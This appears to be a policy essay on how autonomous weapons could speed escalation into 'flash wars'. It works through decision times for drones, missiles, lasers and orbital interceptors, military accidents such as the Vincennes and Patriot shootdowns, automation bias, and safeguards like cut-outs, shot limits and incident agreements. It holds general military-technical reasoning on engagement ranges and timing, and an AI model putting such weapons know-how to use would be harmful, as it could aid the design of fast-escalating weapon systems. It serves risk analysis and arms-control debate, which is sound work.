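A missile that takes 13 minutes to arrive leaves people some time to think, but many weapons are much closer to their targets, and a few act at the speed of light. Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, advised donors to fund research on how such weapons affect the risk of war between great powers. In an online exchange about the report, a reader suggested expecting flash wars wherever the speed of decisions limits escalation more than the speed of weapons does. The reader's examples included short-range fighting, cyber conflict and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Ruhl agreed, but added that a flash war could also make a slower war more likely.

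The response-cycle formula turns this rule into a distance. A weapon with speed *v* travels *v* × *d* while people spend *d* seconds deciding. If the target is nearer than that, an automated reply will hit it before a person would have decided whether to send one.

| Weapon | Distance covered in a 5-minute decision | Distance covered in a 30-second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone, 60 km/h | 5 km | 0.5 km |
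| Faster small drone, 40 m/s | 12 km | 1.2 km |
| Subsonic cruise missile, 250 m/s | 75 km | 7.5 km |
| BrahMos, 3,000 km/h | 250 km | 25 km |
| Mach 5 missile | 480 km | 48 km |
| Laser or radio beam | 90 million km | 9 million km |

The rule sorts cases only roughly. BrahMos batteries 250 km apart are right at the five-minute threshold, but each round of an automated exchange between them would still take about five minutes. A round between drones a kilometre apart would take less than half a minute.

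The same reader argued that a military gains little by replying before the incoming weapons arrive, unless waiting would leave it unable to reply. A defender can therefore spend most of the weapons' flight time deciding, but at close range that time is very short.

### Forces already within reach of each other

A drone flying at 40 metres a second crosses 1 km in 25 seconds. If software takes a second to detect the attack and a tenth of a second to order a reply, each cycle lasts about 26 seconds. If each reply uses twice as many drones as the attack before it (a gain of 2), ten replies take the exchange from one drone to about a thousand in under four and a half minutes. If people spent a minute on each decision, the same ten replies would take a little over 14 minutes. At a range of 100 metres, ten automated replies take 36 seconds.

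Rival forces do get this close. Japan said that on 30 January 2013 a Chinese frigate aimed its fire-control radar, which guides weapons, at a Japanese destroyer about 3 km away in the East China Sea. China denied it. A subsonic missile covers 3 km in 12 seconds. The Japanese crew did not fire, but a program set to treat such a radar signal as an attack would have fired.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses the Phalanx, a shipboard gun that is American warships' last defence against incoming missiles, to show why navies automate at these ranges. It argues that short reaction times threaten to turn human supervisors into liabilities. The Phalanx can hit targets out to very roughly 1.5 km, so a subsonic missile is within its reach for about six seconds.

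The Phalanx fires only at the incoming missile, so the attacker's automated systems have no attack on their own ship to respond to. Automated close-range weapons are more dangerous when they fire back at the launcher. Altmann and Sauer point out that some automatic defences already aim at the source of incoming fire, which blurs the line between defence and attack.

Short-range weapons can't spread a fight far on their own. In June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley, on their disputed border, and at least 24 of them died. They used clubs and stones, partly because a 1996 agreement forbids either side to open fire within 2 km of the line between them. The killing did not spread beyond the valley. Patrols with armed drones could do more damage in less time, but they would need support from longer-range weapons, or links to other patrols, to spread the fight.

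India and Pakistan have both kinds of weapon. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* reports that by 2025 crises there combined missiles, drones, cyber operations and electronic warfare, and left only seconds for some decisions. But the fighting in May 2025 lasted four days, so people can have seconds to decide on one engagement and still have days to decide about the war.

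### How much the drones in Ukraine decide for themselves

Ukraine is the obvious place to look for automated exchanges at short range, because both armies fly huge numbers of drones over the same few kilometres. But so far, people choose most of the drones' targets.

The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small Ukrainian attack drone that dozens of units use, is typical. A pilot flies it towards the enemy and selects a target on a screen. An onboard computer then takes over for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). At 40 metres a second, that distance takes 12 or 13 seconds.

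The main reason for this automation is radio jamming, which often cuts the pilot's link to the drone just before impact. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS found that automatic guidance in the final stretch raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones can then achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine, and one company's guidance module costs $50 to $100.

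CSIS found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that locates, selects and attacks targets entirely on its own. President Zelenskyy announced in 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, but people may still have been steering the machines. Soldiers did so by remote control in a similar operation near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024.

Accounts from later in 2026 are less clear-cut. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explains that an operator can guide a drone to the target area and, if the link then fails, the drone can search for and identify the target on its own. Under the definition used so far, that drone becomes an autonomous weapon once the link fails, because nobody has chosen the particular thing it hits. Another passage describes AI picking out targets in strikes on Russian supply lines, at distances where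 the operator can't keep full control. UNN gives no count of such attacks, so it is hard to tell how much practice has changed since CSIS's findings.

The same expert expects human operators to remain involved for the medium term. A drone that flies 200 km without an operator could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis drone, told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, Ukraine will lose, because machines decide in microseconds while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days." He sells these drones, and his microsecond figure excludes their flight time. But he is right that a slow chain of command can account for nearly all of the time a short-range response takes.

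Sensing also takes time. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognises drones by their sound from up to 4.8 km away and passes on the result within 12 seconds, according to The Decoder. The sound takes about 14 seconds to travel that far. When the alert goes out, a drone flying at 40 metres a second is still about a minute and a half away, long enough for a person to approve a shot.

Zvook's reported false alarm rate is 1.6%. If 1.6% of alarms are false, there is an 80% chance that at least one in a run of 100 is false. A false alarm wastes some ammunition in a war that is already under way, but it could start the shooting on a quiet border with automatic retaliation.

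Cooperation between drones has advanced less than guidance. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war, because people routinely apply it to Russia's mass Shahed drone attacks, which are salvos. In a true swarm, the drones adjust to one another in flight, as 103 American Perdix micro-drones did in a 2016 demonstration. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine were remotely controlled and did not really work together.

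The war is therefore good evidence that jamming pushes armies towards autonomy, but it shows very little about how two automated forces would react to each other, because a person still starts most attacks.

### Weapons put in place beforehand

A military can also move weapons close to possible targets before the fight starts. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars, flies at about 50 metres a second, so one already circling 2 km away when a radar switches on can reach the radar in about 40 seconds, even if it took off from a base hours away.

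Naval mines are the oldest version of this. The American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War sat in deep water and released a homing torpedo when its sensors detected a submarine. The torpedo could cover a kilometre in less than a minute.

In June 2025 Ukraine did something similar on land. In Operation Spider's Web it smuggled drones in trucks to positions near Russian air bases, and it said they hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and their warheads triggered automatically when they detected their targets (Dnes.bg, *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*). One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. No small drone has the battery for that flight, which would take about 28 hours at 40 metres a second, but at the same speed a drone launched from a truck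 a kilometre away arrives in 25 seconds.

Weapons like these make the first strike very fast but do little to speed up later ones. Once a side has used its hidden drones, it has to smuggle in more before it can reply again. Most mines don't respond to the other side's mines.

They can still spread a conflict, depending on what they hit. The aircraft at the Russian bases included long-range bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. A small drone would not normally get near such bombers. That attack came more than three years into a full-scale war, and Russia responded by continuing to bombard Ukraine with long-range weapons. In a crisis between countries still at peace, finding a single truck full of drones outside a bomber base might put both sides on alert.

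### Lasers, microwaves and jamming

A laser beam crosses 10 km in about 33 millionths of a second, but it must then stay on one spot until the material there fails, a period engineers call dwell time. The US Navy's HELIOS laser, installed on the destroyer USS Preble, has a power of about 60 kilowatts. If a target absorbs 12 kilowatts of such a beam as heat in a spot 5 cm wide, melting through 2 mm of aluminium takes about 11 kilojoules, or roughly one second, and melting through 5 mm of steel takes about 77 kilojoules, or more than six seconds.

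Dwell time matters most against many drones. If the laser needs one second to disable each drone and another to swing to the next, it needs 100 seconds for 50 drones. Drones flying at 40 metres a second cover 4 km in that time, so the laser has to start while they are at least that far away. High-power microwaves don't have to hit drones one at a time, because they can damage the electronics of everything in a wide beam. Epirus, an American manufacturer, says its Leonidas weapon disabled 49 drones at once in a demonstration in 2025.

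The drones and missiles these weapons destroy are mostly already on their way. Their reach near the ground is short because the beam can't follow the Earth's curve and air scatters it. The stronger ones are still rare. The American missile shield, Golden Dome, leaves directed-energy weapons to a second stage set for 2035 because the technology isn't ready, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. Pointing a laser at a satellite would be much more provocative than pointing one at a drone, because it could blind a sensor that the satellite's owner relies on to watch for missile launches. It could do this from hundreds of kilometres away in a few thousandths of a second.

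Jamming is far more common, and it also acts almost at once. Although it destroys nothing, it cuts the link people use to supervise their own weapons. What those weapons do next depends on how their designers planned for a lost link.

Many drones in Ukraine are designed to keep tracking and striking their target after the operator loses control, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider, according to Dnes.bg. Operators can lose control because of enemy jamming or because a steep dive breaks the connection between the drone and its communications satellite.

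Drones that choose their own targets pose a greater risk of escalation than drones that finish an attack on a target a person chose. Suppose 200 drones are patrolling a tense border, with a rule to search for targets themselves if they lose contact. The other side switches on a jammer, perhaps only to hide its own troops. Within a second, nobody can intervene in what any of the 200 drones does. The jammer has removed the people who might have kept the gain of the exchange low, though it has not increased the gain itself. A rule to fly home when the link fails would avoid this, but it would let the enemy send the whole patrol home with one jammer, and armies at war have shown little interest in accepting that weakness.

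### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

Missile defence can also leave little or no time for human decisions, even when the missile has thousands of kilometres to fly. An ICBM from North Korea would need about 40 minutes to reach Boston, but its engines burn for only the first three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). During this boost phase, the missile is bright and easy to see, and it has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. A defender who wants to hit it then has at most five minutes to do so.

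Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to do this with interceptors in orbit. Satellites would detect the launch and send a command to an interceptor, which would ram the missile. Each interceptor circles the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch site to reach the missile in time.

The number of interceptors depends heavily on how fast the defence can react. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, call the time between the missile's launch and the interceptor's own launch the "release time". It covers detection, identifying the threat, the decision and sending the command. The interceptor can then fly only until the missile's engines stop:

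*reach* = (burn time − release time) × interceptor speed

They consider release times of 15, 30 and 45 seconds. Even the 45-second case is generous to the defence. An American Physical Society study in 2003 allowed 30 seconds for a solid-fuelled missile to climb above the clouds and another 15 for the defence to work out where it was heading. For liquid-fuelled missiles, which climb more slowly, it allowed 65 seconds in total.

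The table applies the formula to an interceptor that flies at 4 km a second, which they think is the most feasible speed. The last column adds a minute of human deliberation to the 45-second case.

| Missile | Burn time | Reach, 15 s release | Reach, 45 s release | Reach, 105 s release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (North Korea) | 289 s | 1,100 km | 980 km | 740 km |
| Topol (Russia) | 186 s | 680 km | 560 km | 320 km |
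| Possible fast-burning missile | 100 s | 340 km | 220 km | none |

An interceptor that reaches twice as far covers four times the area, so roughly a quarter as many are needed in orbit. Taking an extra minute to decide shortens that reach enough to triple the number of interceptors needed against the Topol missile, and makes it impossible to intercept a missile that burns for 100 seconds.

Giving people minutes to decide would be very expensive. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that stopping ten ICBMs launched at almost the same time would take 7,800 interceptor satellites and cost about $720 billion over two decades, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Stein and colleagues infer that the office assumed a release time of around 15 seconds, which leaves "functionally no decision time". They warn that a system that fast might attack peaceful space launches or small research rockets.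 Budget pressure could therefore remove people from the decision even without a race against an enemy's software.

Intercepting a real attacking missile doesn't escalate an exchange the way a counterattack does, but it could still draw in other countries. If the interceptor destroys the booster but not the warhead, the warhead falls short of its target, and Stein and colleagues note that it could land in an allied country. Destroying another country's satellite launch by mistake would be an unprovoked attack, but a government that had lost one rocket would have hours or days to decide how to respond. The exchange would become much faster only if both sides had armed satellites programmed to defend themselves against each other.

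No country has yet deployed interceptors in orbit, and the American ones are prototypes that have not flown. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* puts the first flight tests in 2027, a final test against a missile in flight in 2029, and possible purchases from 2030. On 1 December 2026, *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider, cited Bloomberg in reporting that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest to write the software that would control the interceptors. The article said their first-round results were not good enough. Other companies remain in the contest.

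Lack of money may end the project before physical limits do. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told Congress in April that he would not produce boost-phase interceptors if they proved unaffordable. In August he warned that the whole project would probably end without more funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. His deputy said in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) that work is continuing for now on money from the 2026 budget. The first stage, due by 2028, relies mostly on systems the Pentagon already owns.

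### One trigger for many weapons

If one alarm can launch a whole force, a single cycle may be enough to spread a fight along an entire front. Suppose two armies face each other along a 500 km front, with a post every 5 km and the opposing posts 1 km apart. If a fight breaks out at one end, a cruise missile would need more than half an hour to fly to the other, but an alarm sent by cable gets there in less than three thousandths of a second. If every post has orders to launch when any post is attacked, 100 groups of drones take off together and reach the enemy 25 seconds later. The whole front is then at war within half a minute, even though the drones are slow and short-ranged.

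Weapons have to cross the distance to their targets, but a conflict can spread as fast as a message travels. This is probably the most serious gap in the argument from travel time. Whether a conflict spreads that fast depends on how widely the armed forces share permission to fire. Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, notes that the drones in a swarm can be miles apart and still change their behaviour in response to messages from one another, so no technical limit confines such links to a single patrol.

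Linking posts in this way also multiplies false alarms. If each of 100 posts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on a given day, and any one of them can launch everything, the chance that the whole front fires by mistake that day is about 9.5%. Requiring two posts to report an attack cuts this to about 0.5%, provided their errors are independent. The errors may well not be independent if the posts run the same software and their sensors pick up the same sunset.

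A single salvo can do a lot of damage. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais and halved the country's oil output, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. The drones probably had fixed coordinates and did not communicate. Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed the attack, while Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran. Neither country openly bombed Iran in reply. The attack didn't start a wider war, but people were deciding whether to answer it, and they spent weeks arguing about who was responsible.

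Fear of losing the force makes a single trigger more tempting. Johnson, in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, argues that AI-enabled swarms could create this use-them-or-lose-them pressure between nuclear-armed powers. Battery life adds to this pressure once drones are in the air, because a small drone with 20 minutes of battery left has to attack, land or be lost within that time, whatever the enemy does.

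### When the launch is final

Some weapons are slow to arrive but cannot be recalled after launch, so the leaders of the side that fires can prevent a mistake only during sensing and decision-making. Automation shortens both. If software cuts a five-minute decision to a tenth of a second, the full cycle of a missile with a 20-minute flight shrinks by only about a fifth, but those leaders lose almost all the time they had to change their minds.

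So the rule about decision speed and weapon speed is misleading for these weapons. Under it, a long-range missile exchange counts as safe because flight takes up most of the cycle, but both sides can commit themselves to far more damage while the first missiles are still in the air.

Short-range weapons can also become impossible to recall. Once a Ukrainian drone has locked on to its target and lost its link, nobody can stop it, and the soldiers on the ground have about 12 seconds to react. The consequences usually don't spread beyond that strike. A long-range missile can reach cities and air bases, so a mistaken launch that nobody can recall is more likely to bring the rest of the other side's forces into the fight.

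Even minutes of flight give a side that fired by mistake time to warn the other what is coming. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos missile, which flew about 124 km into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan did not fire back, and India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later.

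## Whether people can stop an automated engagement in the minutes available

The minutes a weapon spends in flight help only if someone notices that something is wrong, works out what it is and has a way to stop it before the weapon does harm. The best evidence on whether people can do this comes from military accidents. The accidents below were not flash wars, but most of the people involved had between one and seven minutes to act, about as long as a fast missile takes to reach a target at short range.

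### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence system can fire automatically, but people made the decisions that day, so the incident is a fair test of what a trained crew can do with a few minutes and good sensors.

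The timeline below comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which drew on the ship's data tapes. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | The ship's radar detects the airliner just after take-off |
| 06:50 | 40 miles | The crew is sending radio warnings, and somebody reports an F-14 fighter |
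| 06:51 | 28 miles | The captain says he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | The captain holds fire while the aircraft climbs through 10,000 feet |
| 06:53 | 15 miles | Correct altitude reports give way to false reports of a descent |
| 06:54 | about 10 miles | The captain turns the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 partly because a console briefly picked up an identification signal that Iranian F-14s used. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the device set to the airfield's distance instead of tracking the target. One officer suggested that the plane might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

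The crew also came to believe that the plane was diving at them. The sailor updating the captain's team on the plane reported that it was descending, and was shouting by the end, while his own console showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. The captain's large screens couldn't show altitude. A Navy medical team suggested that the explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is sure that an attack is coming may reject information that doesn't fit.

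The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the aircraft was detected, but he had heard about it only some four minutes before he decided. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns jammed. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide.

Rogers waited nearly two more minutes for better evidence after the aircraft reached the 20-mile line he had set. He then received the false report that it was diving, 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. Crist thought this report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, doubted it, because a plane at its true height could still have attacked. Both men were judging their own side, and Crowe put most of the blame on Iran.

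David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, followed the same aircraft on radar and judged that it was no threat. So the time was long enough to judge the aircraft correctly, at least for a crew that wasn't in a gunfight. But an automated exchange is most likely to begin when crews are already frightened and busy, as they were on the Vincennes.

### One minute for a Patriot crew

On the Vincennes, the computer had the aircraft's correct altitude, but crew members reported the wrong one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, believed its computers when they were wrong.

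On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the aircraft electronically and got no answer, probably because its identification equipment had failed. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, summarised publicly in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado changed course. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air traffic. Their training had focused much more on recognising threats than on recognising false alarms.

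In a second accident that week, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned him that a radar was targeting him fired a missile at it and hit a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt. It is the only one of these accidents in which someone fired in response to a weapon system's action, and both parties were American.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In Scharre's account, a false ballistic missile track had appeared on the crew's screens while their launchers were on standby and could not fire. Headquarters ordered the crew to ready the launchers as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers became available, without anyone deciding to shoot. The crew had not realised that keeping the launchers on standby was, in effect, the last safeguard against firing.

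The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software, which makes sense under heavy missile attack. But the batteries dealt with only nine ballistic missiles in the campaign, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. In a standoff where nobody has fired yet, all of its alarms would be false, however good the software is.

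### Why people go along with the machine

Experimenters can produce this misplaced trust, or automation bias, in a laboratory. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Half also had a computer that pointed out problems. The researchers told this half that the gauges were always right and the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

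When the computer missed a problem, students who relied on it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges in front of them contradicted it. So when a reliable but imperfect aid fails, a supervisor using it can do worse than a person with no aid.

People can go along with a machine even after seeing it fail. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers filled a building with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. All 26 volunteers followed a robot that was supposed to lead them out, although it had just guided half of them badly.

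Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended slightly to distrust the advice. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that better training would help but a short course might do harm.

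The students and volunteers were not missile crews, and no lives depended on their answers. But the Patriot crews were fully trained, and their training had pushed them towards trusting the system. Hawley, the Patriot researcher, argues that people are bad at watching an automatic system for hours and then stepping in at the right second. Supervisors also get less practice at overruling a system when it works well.

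### Three minutes with a runaway boat

Sometimes people see the problem at once and still can't stop it. At 3:28 p.m. on 23 June 2025, an unmanned boat in a US Navy test capsized the support boat that was towing it out of a harbour in California. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that an "inadvertent command" had started the unmanned boat's engine.

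The journalist Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the drone boat's autonomous mode. In that mode the drone had to stay 80 metres away from every other object, which was presumably impossible because it was still tied to the towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat overturned, throwing its captain into the water. The drone then turned and headed towards him.

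The captain could not take control of the drone. Another captain saved him by driving his own boat into the gap, and a third crew pulled him out of the water. The incident lasted three minutes. A boat doing 30 knots covers nearly 3 km in that time, so an armed one could have reached many other vessels.

Software failures may also have contributed. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that these included breakdowns in communication between the boat's own systems and the added autonomy software, according to TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. In another test some weeks later, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying the autonomy software. L3Harris says that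 it stands behind its product and that the operator who sent the stray message did not work for the company.

These were unarmed prototypes, and tests are meant to find such faults. But the engineers thought of two sensible, cheap fixes only after somebody nearly died. They added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display clearly which mode they were in.

### Approving a thousand targets a day

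A military can also keep a person in the loop for every attack but give that person little chance to catch a mistake. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system that the software company Palantir supplies to the American military, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

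A total of 1,000 targets in 24 hours doesn't by itself prove that approval was a formality. One officer approving them in turn, without sleep, would have had 86 seconds for each, but armed forces can check many targets at once. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 checks would take 500 hours of work, which 42 people could do in a 12-hour shift. Staff may also have examined many of the targets before the war began.

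The pace could rise much further. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) cites a claim of 4,000 targets in the first four days and a reported American aim of 1,000 strikes in one hour. At that hourly rate, spending half an hour checking each strike would require 500 people working at once. Hehir, who campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, also writes that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" verifying a target.

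How much the checking achieves depends on what the reviewers can see. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch 97% of the errors, as the students without a computer did, would on average let fewer than one through. Reviewers who catch 59% would let about eight through. These percentages come from a gauge-watching experiment and aren't real error rates for air strikes, but outsiders have little else to go on. In an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman complained that the government won't tell the public which systems it uses or how well they work. Hehir reports that when journalists and others pressed the Pentagon about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

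A strike in the Iran war hit a school in Minab, killing about 120 children according to Newsweek, or nearly 200 children and teachers according to Hehir. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

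If old intelligence was the main cause, extra minutes for approval would have helped only if somebody had used them to check newer intelligence. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated record will find that it matches. The Vincennes had a similar weakness, because its captain relied on a single chain of people who repeated one another.

### A circuit breaker that people may not reach

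Scharre argues that a human supervisor may be unable to stop an autonomous weapon because it is out of contact or has a fault that prevents it from obeying. He is replying to Robert Work's idea of the human as "the ultimate circuit breaker", which would suit a stock exchange, where every order passes through the exchange's computers.

People close to an automated system may still be unable to stop it. In one case, a towboat captain was a few metres from a drone but could not send it a command. In 2007, an automated anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during a South African army exercise and killed nine soldiers while its crew and many others stood close by.

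Loss of contact is likely to matter more as navies add drones. The US Navy sent an uncrewed vessel to sea with an aircraft carrier's escort group for the first time in October 2026. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asks what happens to such drones if an enemy sinks the ship that controls them. Such a loss is normal in war, and it would remove the drones' supervisor and quite possibly trigger their self-defence rules at the same moment.

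Work's circuit breaker also helps only if somebody wants to use it. Rogers and the crew who shot down the Tornado could have prevented the launches by doing nothing. They fired because they believed they were under attack, so a better way to stop the missiles would not have saved either aircraft.

### Cut-outs and limits

A hardware cut-out works on the weapon's circuits, so it doesn't depend on the software working correctly. Scharre describes the one on Aegis ships in *Army of None*. When the key to the ship's "fire inhibit switch" is in the off position, no missile can leave the ship, even if the computer sends a launch command. The California drones had a lock that a message could open by mistake, and a physical button is a step towards the Aegis design.

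A cut-out like this would stop a program from firing when its crew doesn't want it to. It might have saved White's F/A-18 if the crew had known the battery was in automatic mode. It can't stop a missile already in the air, and someone must be close enough to operate it, so it wouldn't work for a drone 50 km away.

For weapons out of contact, designers can set limits beforehand on how long the weapon may operate, where it may go and how many shots it may fire. Jamming doesn't remove these limits because the weapon carries them. A faulty program might exceed a limit set in software, but it can't use more missiles or fuel than the weapon has on board.

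The earlier example of two border patrols, which answered every attack with three times as many missiles, can illustrate the effect of a limit on shots. Suppose a patrol may fire only five missiles before it has to ask a person for permission to continue.

| Who has the limit | Missiles A fires | Missiles B fires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Both sides | 5 | 5 | 10 |
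| Only A | 5 | 15 | 20 |

When both sides have the limit, the fight stops after ten shots and people can decide what comes next. When only A has it, the fight is still half the size it would be with no limit, but A has taken 15 missiles and fired five, and its commanders would have to decide under fire whether to continue. A limit therefore reduces the danger even if only one side adopts it, but it puts that side at a disadvantage, which is the main reason to doubt that it would stay in place once a war began.

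None of these limits would have prevented the Vincennes or Tornado shootdowns, because in each case a crew fired a few missiles at a single nearby aircraft. The limits curb the repetition and spread that turn an accident into a flash war.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean a judgement made before launch. It doesn't require a human in the loop, although people often say it does.

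The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and area that match its commander's intent. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator before continuing. Designers must also reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, and test weapons against realistic opponents who adapt. A drone meant to attack only targets a person has chosen must not start choosing its own when it loses contact, including through jamming.

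Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent military need. Weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks under human supervision, such as Patriot and the Phalanx gun, are exempt. The exemption is defensible because these weapons are old, familiar and mostly fire at incoming targets, but they are also the ones with a record of accidents.

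The revised directive is the best-known American policy on autonomy, but like the 2012 version, it excludes cyber weapons. Cyber conflict is the one kind in which a full exchange could take seconds. A program that hacks back needs no review under 3000.09 and is not bound by its limits on time and extent, though other rules, many of them secret, cover cyber operations.

No national directive, however strict, can deal with how two forces will react to each other.

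### Agreements with the other side

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international Autonomous Incidents Agreement to address this problem. They modeled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. After years of collisions and mock attacks, the American and Soviet navies promised to keep their ships at a safe distance and not to simulate attacks on each other, and their officers met every year to review complaints. The proposed agreement would likewise set rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet.

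Such rules don't require anybody to reveal software. If both sides promise to keep their drones 5 km apart, each can check by radar whether the other is keeping the promise. The distance also gives people time to react. A drone flying at 40 metres a second needs a little over two minutes to cross 5 km, which is longer than the Patriot crew had.

The agreement would help most in a surprise encounter between weapons that are working properly, such as when one swarm mistakes another's swerve for an attack. It would do little about a fault like the false track that set off the Patriot battery. Simple rules can also create danger. The California drone had a rule to keep its distance, and it was probably so dangerous because it obeyed that rule while tied to another boat. In a crowded strait, a drone trying to stay away from one ship could head directly for another.

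A hotline helps later in the sequence, by letting one government tell another that an attack was a mistake, but only if there is time to call. In the earlier example of drones a kilometre apart, an automated exchange grew to about a thousand drones in under four and a half minutes, before most officials could have reached a phone. The missile exchange over 200 km took 2.4 hours, long enough for several calls.

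The caller also has to know what happened. After the Vincennes shootdown, the ship's report to its commander contradicted its data tapes on whether the aircraft had been diving, so an American official who phoned Tehran that morning could have honestly passed on false information. A week after the accident in California, the Navy still wouldn't say whether the stray command came from a person or a malfunction. The most useful early message is perhaps a modest one, that the government did not order the attack, has told its forces to hold fire, and is finding out what happened.

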